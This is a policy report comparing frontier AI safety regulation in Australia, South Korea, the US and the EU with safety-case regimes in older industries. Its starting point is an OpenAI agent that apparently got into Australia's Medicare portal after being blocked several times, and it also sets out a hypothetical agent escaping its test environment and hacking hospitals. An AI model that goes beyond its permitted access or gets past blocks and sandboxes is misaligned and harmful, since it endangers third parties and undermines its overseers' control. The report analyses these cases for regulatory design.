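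OpenAI finally sent an email at 2.42 am on 10 September, to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

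OpenAI published an apology on 29 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to parliament's AI inquiry, which held a hearing on 6 October. On 8 October, the Guardian reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write its email to the government, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The government had made mistakes too. In May it had sent its agencies a mandatory advisory about frontier AI. The Department of Home Affairs warned on its page about the advisory that frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* adds that the time between a flaw being found and being exploited was shrinking from days to hours. The Medicare portal was one of these old systems. After the breach, the minister responsible for Services Australia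 asked the agency to move the portal's data to a better-protected site.

### The Rapid Review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review with the country's main cyber security bodies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review would assess whether existing laws, government procedures and information sharing were good enough for a cyber incident involving AI, and whether existing offences and penalties would deter one.

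On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It kept the report itself secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The recommendations include:

- consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of safety incidents such as misaligned behaviour or cyberattacks by agents
- explore legal protections that would make companies more willing to report incidents and near misses
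- consider new criminal penalties for companies
- train agency staff in AI, strengthen basic cyber defences and connect fewer government systems to the internet
- work out what the AI Safety Institute needs in order to do technical research and evaluate models
- encourage frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia
- report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in national crisis plans

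Several of the recommendations are only for officials to look into something. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, but the written recommendation is for the government to consider mandatory reporting.

The criminal proposal would punish "egregious" breaches of regulations and create a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

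With an offence of this kind, prosecutors could bring a case without showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agent to break in. They would argue about whether the company's precautions were reasonable, and its safety plan would probably become evidence. A company would have a good defence if it had followed a careful plan, but ignoring its own plan would count heavily against it.

The Australian Federal Police have not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare breach. They said they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

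### The duties proposed in November

The government announced its own proposals on the same day. It had already said in July, before it knew about the breach, that it would legislate national AI standards. The breach gave it a reason to include specific duties for frontier developers. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. A company would have to:

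- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation of its models
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- maintain and publish a safety plan
- respond when standards and rules change

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that break them. The AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments. The government expects to announce more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027.

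The Australian government hasn't yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk, a reportable incident or "rapidly", or said how large the penalties would be. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies are so rich it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people who run them should face criminal liability.

A parliamentary committee has since suggested how some of this could work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report. The committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. For companies that train models abroad, which for now include the leading US developers, it suggests using the international network of AI safety institutes.

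The government would also like frontier developers to train models in Australia, because it thinks this would give it more "access and influence". The committee recommends that Australian agencies get early access to models trained there. But a government that is trying to attract these companies may be reluctant to regulate them strictly.

It may also struggle to find staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents will come from. The society wants the government to set requirements for their skills.

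### Which duties would have changed the outcome

A duty to report incidents would have helped. If Australia had used New York's 72-hour limit, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. A reporting law would presumably also name an office to receive the report, which could have saved several of the nine days the news took to reach the Prime Minister's office.

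The flaw in the portal was open the whole time. An agent had found it while looking up spending on skin medicines, so a criminal looking for flaws could probably have found it too. Earlier notice would have let Services Australia close it in August.

But Australia would need a broad definition of an incident. The breach hurt nobody, so it would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the US state laws. The Rapid Review's wording, "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", would cover it. That wording could also produce many trivial reports unless the government sets a minimum threshold, such as an agent getting into an outside system without permission.

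Security controls could have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed it. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that time. OpenAI could have restricted what its agents could send to outside websites, and set up an alert for any agent that kept trying to get in after a site had refused it access. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, so there was probably a pattern to detect.

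The proposed duty covers development as well as deployment, so it could apply to an internal model like this one. That would settle for Australia whether the rules cover internal models, which is still disputed in the EU. But "maintain security controls" is as vague as the promises in many company plans, and OpenAI would say it already had security controls in place in June. The duty would have changed the outcome only if the regulator had required something specific, such as monitoring every agent with internet access.

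Independent evaluation would probably have made less difference. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before or after its release, and this model was experimental. A test might have shown that it could hack, but OpenAI had been treating some of its models as highly capable in cybersecurity since February. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance. They couldn't have read billions of runs, but they could have asked who was watching the agents and what happened when one misbehaved.

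The duty to publish a safety plan would have changed nothing by itself, since OpenAI had published its plan for California the month before the breach. The duty to manage "serious risks" might not have helped either, because a company could reasonably take that phrase to mean dangers such as biological weapons, not an agent breaking into a statistics website.

A company that expects a large fine has more reason to prevent a breach, but also more reason to keep quiet about one that nobody else has noticed. OpenAI found this breach and reported it, though late, and Australia might otherwise never have known. The committee therefore recommends "limited-use" protections. Regulators could not use the information in a company's mandatory report to penalise it, but could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what they found. Piper Alderman notes that the government's November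 announcement does not mention such protections, although the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore them.

None of the six duties would have fixed the portal. That was Services Australia's job, and the May advisory had already told agencies to deal with old systems. A better safety plan at OpenAI would have protected the portal from OpenAI's agents but not from anyone else's.

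### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. A presidential decree fills in many of the details.

Under Article 6, the Minister of Science and ICT must write a national AI plan every three years. The minister consults other ministries and local governments, and a national committee chaired by the president must approve the plan. It covers areas such as investment, training specialists, and making AI safe and trustworthy. Safety is one of many goals, and the government's main aim is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

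The Act also has rules for "high-impact" AI, which covers listed uses such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies that provide these systems need a risk management plan, human oversight and records of the steps they took. The Act treats companies that already take equivalent steps under another law as compliant, so a medical device maker, for instance, may not have to set up a second process for the same risks.

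Article 32 contains the duties closest to those in US state laws. It applies to AI systems above a computing threshold, which the decree sets at 10^26 operations. The developer must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents

The developer must then submit the results to the science ministry. The submission is closer to an EU model report than to a Californian safety plan, because it describes what the company did. Article 32 doesn't require the company to publish the submission, and the ministry doesn't have to approve anything before a release. The ministry can set out in a notice how companies should meet the duties.

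### Which models it covers

Article 32 covers a system only if its training used enough computing power, it uses the most advanced technology available, and its risks could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions.

That is surprising, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train models, had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If this is even roughly right, Grok 4 passed the computing threshold in 2025. The ministry may have wanted confirmed figures, which developers rarely publish, or it may have decided that existing models didn't meet the other conditions. Developers have released much more capable models since January, so the ministry's answer may no longer hold.

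The extra conditions should keep the law from covering routine models, as some worried SB 1047's threshold would. But the conditions make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it has to comply.

### Small fines and a grace period

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a company breaks Article 32, the ministry first has to investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only for disobeying that order. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation, about 50 times South Korea's maximum.

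The order probably matters more than the fine. A frontier developer could easily afford $20,000, but it might not want to defy a government in a large market. Still, a company loses little by waiting to comply until the ministry catches it.

The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027. During that time it investigates only exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights. It began by publishing guidelines and opening a help desk for companies. The grace period makes sense for small firms that have never dealt with such rules, but the case for it is weaker for the few companies that could reach 10^26 operations, because they already write safety plans for other governments.

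Foreign companies that exceed certain revenue or user thresholds, such as a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a representative there. The representative submits the Article 32 results and gives the ministry a point of contact. Failing to appoint one is among the few violations that carry a fine directly. Australia had no such arrangement in September, when OpenAI's warning ended up in a public inbox.

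If the same agent had broken into a Korean government portal in June, though, the Act might not have done much more. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident to the ministry. It is also unclear whether an experimental model inside OpenAI would have counted as a covered system, and the breach was too minor to clearly qualify as an exception to the grace period.

### What the national plan asks of the company plan

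Neither country requires its national plan to set out what a company's safety plan must achieve. Australia's plan of December 2025 didn't require company plans. The November proposals would require them, but don't specify how much risk is acceptable or how quickly a company should detect a break-in by an agent. South Korea requires a national plan and company risk management in the same Act, but doesn't require the national plan to set goals for companies' risk management.

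South Korea could connect its national strategy to company plans more easily than Australia could. Its science ministry writes the national plan and can also specify how companies must meet Article 32, so it could set a goal in the plan and a corresponding duty in the Article 32 requirements. In Australia, the best opportunity may be the review of national crisis plans. If officials decide that an AI-driven attack on hospitals is a serious hazard, for example, the new regulator could require each developer to show how its thresholds and safeguards address it.

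A government could, for example, require developers to detect within 24 hours any agent that enters an outside system without permission. OpenAI could meet that requirement with automatic alerts, human reviewers or tighter limits on internet access. If the rule had applied in June, the 54-day delay would clearly have violated it, whether or not OpenAI's controls were judged "appropriate".

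## Older industries in which a regulator reviews each company's plan

AI safety plans have not been compulsory long enough to show whether they reduce harm, but other industries have more experience with compulsory plans. The largest US banks and the operators of Britain's offshore oil platforms, US chemical plants and factories that use toxic chemicals have all had to write their own plans for reducing a risk to the public, and researchers or government auditors have studied the results.

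### Offshore oil: a safety case for each platform

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. At the time, Britain regulated platforms mainly through detailed rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that these rules encouraged a "compliance mentality" and gave companies little incentive to study the risks of their own workplaces. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring every operator to write a safety case.

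In an offshore safety case, the operator argues that a particular installation is safe enough to run, much as Google DeepMind does for a model before broad release. Under regulations made in 1992, the operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk to workers from major accidents to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable". This roughly means that it could leave out a precaution only if the cost was far out of proportion to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, then decided whether to accept the case. Since 30 November 1995 it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case. No AI law covered so far gives a regulator that power over a model.

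HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the first round of reviews. Companies submitted all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline in November 1993. When HSE's assessors had a serious objection, they sent the operator a formal note. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes on problems that the operator had to solve before HSE would accept the case, and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance. Operators had resolved all but 43 of these. HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by March 1995 but had finished 92.

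HSE also looked at what a sample of its notes had achieved. About 10% led to a tangible safety improvement, 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and 45% only produced extra information. The substantial improvements included the replacement of six mooring lines on a floating platform and the withdrawal of a drilling rig from the UK market by its owner, after HSE objected that the case didn't show the risks were tolerable. The changes HSE listed cost between £10,000 and £8 million each.

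HSE says that operators assess their platforms more thoroughly, and propose improvements themselves, because they know somebody will check. This effect could justify a process in which nine out of ten objections produce only more text. It seems plausible, but HSE admits that it couldn't measure it.

Some operators of new platforms submitted their design cases too late for HSE's comments to have much influence on the project. HSE pointed out that a detailed case will almost inevitably come late, because the details emerge as the design develops. AI developers have a worse version of this problem, since they often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

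### Whether the platforms became safer

HSE first estimated the benefit using the safety cases for 13 installations, multiplying each worker's yearly risk of death by the number of workers. One platform from 1978 had 155 people on board, or about 310 workers including those on leave ashore. The operator estimated each worker's yearly risk at 0.0039, which gives 310 × 0.0039 = 1.2 expected deaths a year. The planned improvements would reduce that risk to 0.00083, which gives about 0.26 expected deaths a year.

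Expected deaths across all 13 installations fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. The operators and their contractors made these predictions, assuming that the operators would complete all the planned work. HSE warned that some of the changes had commercial or other causes.

Acheampong and colleagues studied records of hydrocarbon releases (leaks of oil or gas) from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for the type, age and location of each installation. Releases fell by an average of 3.2% a year, which compounds to about 41% over 16 years.

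Acheampong and colleagues attribute the decline to the efforts of both the companies and the regulator, but their evidence doesn't establish that safety cases caused it:

- their data start after the rules took effect, so they can't compare releases before and after
- they have no comparison group of platforms without safety cases
- when they add the oil price to the model, the downward trend is no longer statistically significant
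- when they estimate each year separately, releases stay close to the 1995 level until 2004 and then fall, apart from an implausible jump in 2011

The last point makes it harder to credit the safety cases, because HSE had accepted the first round of them by the end of 1995. A slow change in how companies manage safety could explain the delay, but so could many other things.

More recent figures are encouraging. HSE (2022) counted four deaths offshore in ten years, and 91 hydrocarbon releases in 2021, down from an average of 215 a year between 1992 and 2012. Provisional HSE data published by the industry's trade association, OEUK, in *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) show no major releases in 2024 or 2025, compared with almost ten a year between 1992 and 2012. "Significant" releases, the next category down, fell from 27 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. Production has fallen since its peak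 in 1999, which probably explains part of the long-term decline in releases.

HSE still finds many problems on platforms whose safety cases it has accepted. In 2021 it notified operators of 752 cases of non-compliance. It later inspected 13 operators under a special programme because the industry's safety record had stopped improving, according to HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme* (2025). HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (December 2025) reported continuing serious failings in how operators seal off equipment before working on it. These failings are close to the one that led to the safety case regime, since the Piper Alpha disaster began with a leak from a pump that workers had restarted after maintenance.

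The government's own later review adds little evidence. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, found the regime "fit for purpose" based mainly on the opinions of people who work with it. When asked whether a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards, 20 of 21 industry respondents agreed, as did 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. The samples are small, and the industry helped design the system.

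Safety cases probably made platforms safer, but nobody has shown by how much. The comparison with AI is also limited, because engineers understand how gas leaks and burns, and a platform stays in service for decades, so a good safety case remains useful for years. A safety case for an AI model may be out of date a few months later, when the next model is released.

### How a safety case became paperwork

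On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, the defence company BAE Systems had drawn it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

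The inquiry's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. A careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the consultants' fees exceeded £3 million and that the exercise took resources away from managing safety.

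This was a military programme outside HSE's regime, so it isn't evidence that offshore safety cases were as bad. But it shows that a long document and an independent adviser don't guarantee that anyone has looked for the real danger. An AI company that has released ten models without a catastrophe could easily come to see the report on the eleventh in the same way.

Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that the inquiry recommended safety cases that are shorter, easy to understand and written by the organisations themselves. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave. Offshore operators have struggled with the same problem. They told Burger's review that their safety cases kept growing, which made them harder to use. The one operator who disagreed with the majority described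 the safety case as something "that few people read".

This is a reason to be cautious about laws that make AI plans longer. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more detail than California does. That detail helps a reviewer, but the engineers who run a test also need to be able to find in the plan when they must stop it.

### Banks: plans that regulators can reject

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called "living wills". In its plan, a bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without damaging the wider financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review each plan.

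If the two agencies agree that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the bank what is wrong and set a deadline for fixing it. If the bank misses the deadline, the agencies may impose stricter requirements, such as making it hold more capital. If it still doesn't fix the plan, they can eventually order it to sell parts of its business.

Regulators reviewed several rounds of plans before rejecting one. Banks filed the first plans in July 2012. According to the Federal Reserve, the agencies found significant gaps and issued guidance in April 2013 on five obstacles that banks had to address. These included running out of cash and facing separate insolvency proceedings in several countries at once. Banks filed a second round in October 2013, and the agencies sent each bank comments in August 2014.

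On 13 April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected five of the eight plans in the next round, those of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal, 2016, *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans*). The banks had until 1 October to fix the problems (Federal Reserve, 2016).

The agencies disagreed about two other banks' plans. The FDIC would have rejected Goldman Sachs's and the Federal Reserve would have rejected Morgan Stanley's, but neither agency could reject a plan alone. If either could have, seven of the eight banks' plans would have been rejected.

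In December 2016 the agencies found that four of the five banks had fixed their rejected plans. They barred the fifth, Wells Fargo, from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it fixed its plan, which took until April 2017. Later reviews mostly found smaller weaknesses. In June 2024 the agencies criticised how four banks, including Citigroup, planned to wind down their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The FDIC thought Citigroup's problem was serious enough to reject the plan, but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so the milder finding stood.

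A regulator that can reject a plan can therefore get a better one, at least when it explains what it wants and can restrict a company that doesn't comply. But the first joint rejections came almost four years after the first plans, whereas OpenAI's cyber rating went from High to Critical in about seven months.

None of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether their improved plans would work. The nearest test came in March 2023, when customers of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse were withdrawing money so quickly that it could not survive without help. The Swiss authorities had spent years preparing for the failure of a large bank and had a resolution plan ready, but they instead arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS over a weekend, with public guarantees and emergency loans.

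The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, reviewed the case later that year and concluded that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative. The preparation may also have helped the authorities by giving them a fallback if the talks with UBS failed. Still, they decided that a plan made for exactly this situation was riskier than an improvised deal. A few months earlier, US regulators had reviewed a separate plan for Credit Suisse's American business and found shortcomings, but none serious enough to reject it.

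An AI safety plan could have the same problem. A company might promise to withdraw a model if its safeguards fail. But if thousands of businesses depend on that model, the company's managers and the government could both decide that withdrawing it is too dangerous. Practising the withdrawal beforehand would make the promise more believable.

### Chemical plants: site plans beneath national plans

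The closest parallel to the layers of AI policy is a US programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists. Congress authorised it in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the rules, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, in April 2007.

Plants that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it to the department. Plants that the department considered high-risk had to assess their weaknesses and write a site security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering matters such as controlling access, vetting staff and protecting computer systems. The department reviewed the plan, inspected the site, and approved the plan or asked for changes. Congress did not let it reject a plan because a particular measure was missing, so one plant could rely on guards and another on fences and cameras, as long as both met the standard.

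Two broader plans, both reliant on voluntary cooperation, existed alongside these rules. The National Infrastructure Protection Plan set aims and a common way of assessing risk for all critical industries, and a sector plan applied these to the chemical industry. The department judged each plant against the 18 standards, so the standards connected the national aims to individual sites. US policy on frontier AI has a national strategy and company plans, but no federal standards to connect them.

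The department was slow to review the plans. By the end of 2011, more than four years after it issued the rules, it had approved none. In April 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 3,120 plans in the queue. The GAO estimated that the department, at 30 to 40 reviews a month, would need another seven to nine years to finish.

The department did much better than that, partly by simplifying its reviews, and the GAO reported in 2018 that the backlog was gone. In 2014, Congress had also created a faster route for plants in the two lower risk tiers, which could skip the usual review if they adopted a list of prescribed measures. By April 2017, only 2 of almost 2,500 eligible plants had used it. Many had already written an ordinary plan by then, and the prescribed measures were strict.

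In 2015 the GAO found that nearly half of the plants inspected for compliance were not fully following their approved plans. The department had not fined any of them, because officials thought helping plants comply was more productive.

In January 2021 the GAO identified eight other federal programmes on chemical safety or security that overlapped with this one. At least 550 of about 3,300 plants were subject to more than one programme, and six of the eight had some requirements or guidance that duplicated the programme's security standards. The cost of this duplication was probably limited, since plants could reuse documents written for another programme.

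The same report found a gap that may have mattered more: the law exempted more than 1,600 water and wastewater facilities, even though many of them store dangerous chemicals such as chlorine. Other programmes covered these facilities, but four of the 18 security standards had no equivalent in any of them. The number of programmes covering a site is therefore a poor guide to how well they protect it. An AI developer could likewise have to report to California, New York and the EU without any regulator checking the test environment where its agents run.

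The programme ended on 28 July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire. The department could no longer require site security plans, inspect plants or check their workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists. The national and sector plans still existed, and the department still offered voluntary advice, but neither required plants to keep their guards.

No one can say how much safety the country lost, because terrorist attacks on chemical plants are so rare that their absence proves little. The GAO's figures measure how well the department ran the programme, not how many attacks it prevented. AI regulators will have the same problem if they judge their success by counting catastrophes.

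### Toxic chemicals: a measured effect that faded

The best measurement of this kind of regulation comes from state laws on toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 states required factories to study how they used these chemicals and write a plan for reducing pollution. The states generally let each factory decide what to change. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out.

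Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, studied the results in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared the change in pollution at plants that had to plan with the change at plants in other states. This comparison removes the effect of anything that reduced pollution everywhere, such as better technology or new federal rules.

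Plants that were required to plan released about 30% fewer pounds of toxic chemicals than similar plants that weren't. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, and after that Bennear could no longer detect it.

The findings call for some caution because factories reported their own releases, and a pound of a mildly toxic chemical counted as much as a pound of a very dangerous one. States that adopted such laws may also have differed from the rest in ways the comparison doesn't capture. But this evidence is much stronger than that from the offshore studies, because it includes both a comparison group and data from before many of the laws.

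The fading effect fits Coglianese and Lazer's explanation of why planning can work without enforcement. A factory that has to examine its processes may find that it is wasting chemicals it paid for, which gives it its own reason to stop. Once it has made the profitable changes, it finds fewer in the next round of planning. AI developers may also discover some cheap precautions by planning, such as an alert for agents that keep trying to enter a website that has blocked them. Delaying a release is expensive, so a duty to plan probably won't be enough to make a company do it.

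### Conditions that went with success

Four regimes are too few to prove what makes this kind of regulation work, but some differences between them are suggestive.

Regulators could learn most where they counted frequent, minor failures. Offshore operators report gas leaks even if nothing ignites, so HSE gets dozens of warnings a year even though deaths have become rare. The toxic chemical laws used yearly figures for every large plant. California and New York don't collect most of this kind of information, because their definitions of a critical safety incident leave out most escapes and thefts that hurt nobody. The nearest equivalent to HSE's leak figures would be a count of every time an AI agent entered an outside system without permission.

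A regulator's power to refuse a plan seems to matter when safety costs the company money. Banks rewrote their plans after regulators rejected them in 2016, and some offshore operators paid for new equipment to get their safety cases accepted. Factories cut pollution without the threat of rejection, but many of their changes probably saved them money.

A regulator can only use the power to refuse plans effectively if it has enough staff. HSE reviewed 216 safety cases in about two years, while the Department of Homeland Security had approved no plans after four years. Frontier AI regulators have far fewer companies to review, which should help, but each new model may need a new judgement, and the AI Office has not yet shown publicly that it can test a model.

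Even a well-staffed regulator has to keep inspecting after it approves a plan. Nearly half of the chemical plants in the GAO's 2015 figures had departed from their approved plans. Those plants had fences and gates that an inspector could see, whereas a change in how an AI company monitors its agents would be much harder to notice from outside.

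## Where the layers close gaps and where they duplicate work

No frontier AI regulator has all the powers that HSE has over an offshore safety case. The table shows what public bodies can do with a company's safety plan under each regime, as of early December 2026.

| | Receive | Review | Approve | Verify | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Full plan, from companies that signed the Code | AI Office can, mostly after release | No | Information requests and model evaluations, since August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026 |
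| California | No, the company publishes it | No body has this duty | No | Only by investigating | Up to $1 million per violation, since January 2026 |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | No, unless DIGIT asks for it | DIGIT may | No | Only by investigating | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, plans from 1 January 2028 | No, the company publishes it | No body has this duty | No | Yearly outside audit, from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
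| US federal government | No | No | No | Voluntary tests, and auditors under the accord by 31 December 2026 | Only for unfair or deceptive practices |
| South Korea | Results of risk management, not the plan | Ministry can order corrections | No | Ministry can investigate | Up to 30 million won, not before late January 2027 |
| Australia, bill due in 2027 | Company would publish it | Not yet specified | Not proposed | Tests by the AI Safety Institute | "Significant penalties" |
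| United Kingdom | No | No | No | Voluntary tests | No |

The regimes overlap most in punishment. Three state attorneys general could each sue a company that broke a promise in its plan in 2028, and the AI Office could fine the company if the same conduct breached the AI Act. The RAISE Act's final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both make their duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so paying a penalty in one state wouldn't settle the matter in the other.

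### One incident under four laws

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer is testing an agent built on an unreleased model, which took more than 10^26 operations to train. The developer has signed the EU's Code and counts as a large frontier developer in all three states. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the network of a company that runs hospitals in New York and France. The hospitals' systems go down, and a patient in New York dies because treatment comes too late. The developer learns all this at 9 am on day 0, while some of the hospitals are still offline.

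| Due | Who gets the report | Why it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A suitable authority, such as the police, under all three state laws | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Day 2 | EU AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Day 3 | New York's DIGIT | Loss of control that causes death or injury |
| Day 3 | Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | Same definition as New York |
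| Day 5 | EU AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| Day 10 | EU AI Office | Death |
| Day 15 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Same definition as New York |
| Every four weeks | EU AI Office | Update until the company resolves the incident |
| 60 days after resolution | EU AI Office | Final report |

The developer would probably send the AI Office one first report, by the earliest deadline that applies. The two-day limit is doubtful because it requires the disruption to be irreversible, and hospitals usually get their systems back. The five-day limit seems a better fit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Illinois's limit as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours.

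The reporting deadlines start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened. California's law requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, according to City & State (2025). If the developer had strong evidence on day 0 but didn't confirm the agent's role until day 6, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due on day 3 and its report to California on day 21.

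With slightly different facts, some of these reports would not be due at all:

- If nobody had died or been injured, the three states would probably get no report, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.
- If the agent had been following its instructions, the developer could argue that it never lost control. Neither New York nor Illinois defines "loss of control".
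- If the developer had trained and tested the model in Texas and the hospitals were in Ohio, New York might get no report. Its Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and an unreleased model isn't deployed.
- If training had taken 5 × 10^25 operations, only the EU's rules would apply.

The developer must file five initial reports for the fatal attack, but probably only one, to the AI Office, if the same attack causes no injuries. The state laws duplicate each other most for incidents that the authorities would learn about from the news anyway, such as a death in a hacked hospital.

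### Repeated forms and different checks

California, New York and Illinois require much of the same paperwork. New York and Illinois ask for the same four things on their incident forms: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California also asks about internal use, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. A developer could probably write one page that satisfies all three states. Large developers must also send each state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They can use the same text for all three states, but must still make twelve submissions a year.

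Illinois also copied New York's registration scheme but requires companies to renew every year instead of every two, so a company will often file nearly identical lists of owners and contacts in both states.

The EU asks for more detail, including a root cause analysis. Signatories must also search news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users and other businesses a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that does this may find incidents it would otherwise never have reported.

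The Illinois audit also differs in substance. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, although the company may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in a report, including whether the responsible senior staff have the authority they need. The state gets only a redacted copy of that report, so the auditor will see more than the officials who enforce the law.

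Even within the EU, one event can lead to two reports. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, under Article 73, from the model developer's duty under Article 55. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, if a system that prioritises emergency calls fails, the company that sells it and the developer of the underlying model could each have to file a report. This seems worth the extra work, because the seller knows what happened to the callers and the developer is more likely to know why the model failed.

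### What the duplication costs

Opponents of separate state laws object mainly to their cost. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* warns that AI companies could face 50 different safety standards and reporting agencies. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state bills impose out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits, and that the US Constitution limits states' power to do this. Perault and Ramaswamy both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Supreme Court has not been very receptive to this kind of argument. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farmers affected were in other states.

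Estimates of what these laws cost a developer are hard to find. The most concrete public figure is New York's budget of $10.4 million for carrying out its Act, which large developers will cover through fees. Illinois also charges developers for its costs. If Illinois spent the same amount, and each state split its costs equally among five companies, each company would pay about $4.2 million a year to the two states combined. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Staff time, lawyers and the Illinois audit would add to this, but a second and third version of nearly the same report should cost much less than the first.

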